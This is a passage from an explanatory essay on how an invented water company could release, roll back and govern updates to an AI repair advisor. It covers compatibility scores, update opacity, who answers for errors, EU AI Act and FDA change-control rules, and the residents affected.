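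**Staged release.** *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends sending 5% to 10% of traffic to a new version for 24 to 48 hours. That suits a service with thousands of users, but at ten faults a day, the new version would handle at most two faults in that time. The company should instead use the new version on half its shifts for a month or more, and keep each dispatcher on one version so that no dispatcher has to remember the weaknesses of both.

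Holding back a good update also delays its benefits. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that put every retrained model through a two-stage trial before full release. When retraining took few resources, removing the trial improved results on 11 of 13 data streams. The study weighted all errors equally and involved no person who had to relearn the model's weaknesses, so the case for a trial is stronger at the water company than these results suggest.

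Sadeghian and colleagues' system distinguishes two reasons for returning to the old version. If the new model is merely worse, retraining can resume after a pause, or sooner in an emergency. If the incoming data are corrupt, the system blocks retraining until the data recover or a long time limit expires. The company could use the same rule when a batch of pressure sensors fails. When there are too few reliable labels to retrain, the system keeps the current model and alerts a person.

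A rollback is also an update, and it becomes more disruptive with time. In the 1,000-fault example, the old version is right on 700 of the 850 faults that the new version gets right, so going back has a compatibility score of only 0.82. That matters little in the first week, when dispatchers still know the old version. OpenAI, for example, began withdrawing its GPT-4o update within four days. After six months, going back could confuse people as much as the original release did.

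### Frequent or rare releases

Cursor's five-hour cycle for Composer corrects faults quickly, and its users soon see whether an edit works. When deciders take longer to find out whether a choice worked, the drawbacks of a release can outweigh its benefits.

Suppose the invented dispatchers need a month to learn the new version's errors, after which they catch 80% of those too. They would then accept 30 wrong plans per 1,000 faults, compared with 40 before the update. At 300 faults a month, the release would lead to 18 more accepted errors in the first month and 3 fewer in each later month, so it would take six more months to break even. If the company released an update like this every month, it would never see the benefit.

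Small updates disturb people less each time, but if each update keeps 98% of the original model's remaining right answers, only 78% are left after twelve updates. The company should therefore also compute the compatibility score against the version that dispatchers know best.

In *Diachronic and synchronic variation in the performance of adaptive machine learning systems*, Hatherley and Sparrow (2023) warn that medical AI which keeps learning may change faster than clinicians can adapt. They add that copies at different hospitals will come to behave differently if each learns from its own patients. A doctor who works at two hospitals would then have to know two systems, and patients at one might get worse care. Training one model on records from all the hospitals prevents this, but that model may suit each hospital less well.

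The invented company seems better off releasing new versions rarely and announcing each one. It can retrain every month to see what a new version would offer, and release one perhaps twice a year. But if an error could injure someone, the company should fix it immediately and announce the fix separately.

### Updates that users cannot understand

Dispatchers can read a notice that the advisor has changed and still not know why. Hatherley calls this problem update opacity, which occurs when even experts can't work out why the current version answers the same input differently from an earlier one. If the advisor proposed a clamp in March and proposes a new valve for an identical fault in April, the dispatcher can't tell whether its advice has become better or worse.

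One objection is that this holds AI to a double standard, because human experts change their minds without explaining themselves and doctors follow revised guidelines without knowing the reasons for each revision. Hatherley replies that a person can answer questions about a change, that small changes in training data can alter a model's behaviour drastically, and that one model can affect millions of decisions.

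The last two replies are convincing. The first is weaker now that language models can answer questions too, but a fluent answer from the April version doesn't prove what changed in training. Hatherley similarly argues that software for explaining differences between versions would only approximate the real causes and could make people overconfident.

Hatherley also considers "update cards", which describe changes in a model's accuracy, data and known weaknesses. They are impractical for a system that changes every other day, and they don't explain individual answers. For high-stakes work, Hatherley often prefers a simpler model whose reasoning people can follow. The company can do this in part. If its small reward model ranks the plans, the company can state in the release note that April's version gives more weight to hours without water, but the larger model that writes the plans would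 remain opaque.

### Who answers for the result

A decider can answer only for what they had a fair chance to know. If the company replaces the model overnight without telling anyone, it can't reasonably blame a dispatcher for trusting a kind of plan that had been sound for a year. The invented company could divide responsibility in advance:

| What went wrong | Who answers | Record needed |
|---|---|---|
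| The dispatcher ignored a reading that contradicted the plan | The dispatcher | What the screen showed |
| The new version failed on faults that the tests had flagged | The manager who approved the release | Test results and the signed approval |
| Nobody had tested a common type of fault | The head of development | The list of tests |
| The dispatcher had no time to check | The manager who set the workload | Staffing and time per fault |

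The residents shouldn't have to work out which row applies. The company answers to them in every case, even if it later recovers the cost from a supplier.

### Legal duties in the European Union

The main duties in the EU's AI Act concern systems it classes as high-risk. Article 14 requires the provider, usually the developer, to design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively. These people must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Article 26 requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A dispatcher who needs permission to refuse a plan would probably lack the necessary authority.

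Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems that continue to learn after release to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs. They must also mitigate any such feedback loops. Retraining a model on human choices that its own advice influenced creates this kind of loop. Lawyers could dispute whether a model retrained only once a month "continues to learn", but the risk is the same.

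These duties don't apply yet. An amending regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. The National Law Review reports that the regulation moved the date for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those in critical infrastructure, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The postponed duties include human oversight, automatic logging and accuracy, according to the business federation FEDIL. For AI inside regulated products such as medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028. The duty to support staff's understanding of AI already applies, as Data Protection Report (2026) notes.

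The Act's high-risk list covers AI used as a safety component in water supply, and the Act's recitals give monitoring water pressure as an example. An advisor that only suggests routine repairs may not be covered, but one that helps decide when to isolate a contaminated main is more likely to be. A company that substantially modifies a high-risk system it bought can also take on the provider's duties, so the invented company should check whether retraining a supplier's model would have this effect before it does so.

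### Pre-approved changes in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can authorise some updates to medical AI in advance. A manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan with its application. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it covers without a new application for each one (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). Other changes may still need a new submission.

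Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan* divides the plan into three parts: the intended changes, the methods for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their effects. The current version of the guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). The law firm Knobbe Martens notes that FDA guidance doesn't create legally enforceable duties. Article 43 of the EU's AI Act treats planned changes in a similar way. A provider can change a learning system without a new assessment if it defined the change during the original one.

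Choosing the tests before seeing the new model makes it harder to excuse a bad result. But a plan protects people only if someone checks that the manufacturer follows it. Hatherley and Sparrow report that critics faulted an earlier FDA proposal for giving little indication of how monitoring would work and for suggesting that manufacturers might do it themselves.

### The people affected by the decision

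Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, objects that work on human oversight usually centres on the professional who uses the AI and neglects the person affected by the decision. A doctor or caseworker may exercise sound judgement while the patient or applicant has no chance to understand or question what is happening. On this view, the AI and the professional could pass every test as a pair and still treat people badly.

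Ji is mainly concerned with life-shaping decisions, such as choosing a career, and a street repair is rarely one. The AI Act also aims to protect the people affected, though it does so through the overseer. But the objection does reveal a gap, because the model learns from the dispatchers' preferences, and the residents who spend a night without water have no say in its training. A plan that is convenient for the control room can therefore score well for years even if it serves residents badly.

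The law gives those residents little help. Article 86 of the Act entitles people to an explanation of certain decisions based on high-risk AI, but it excludes critical infrastructure, including water supply. The invented company could partly make up for this by letting residents challenge repair decisions and help set the objectives. It should also compare hours without water by district before each full release, and block any version that improves the average by making one district wait longer.
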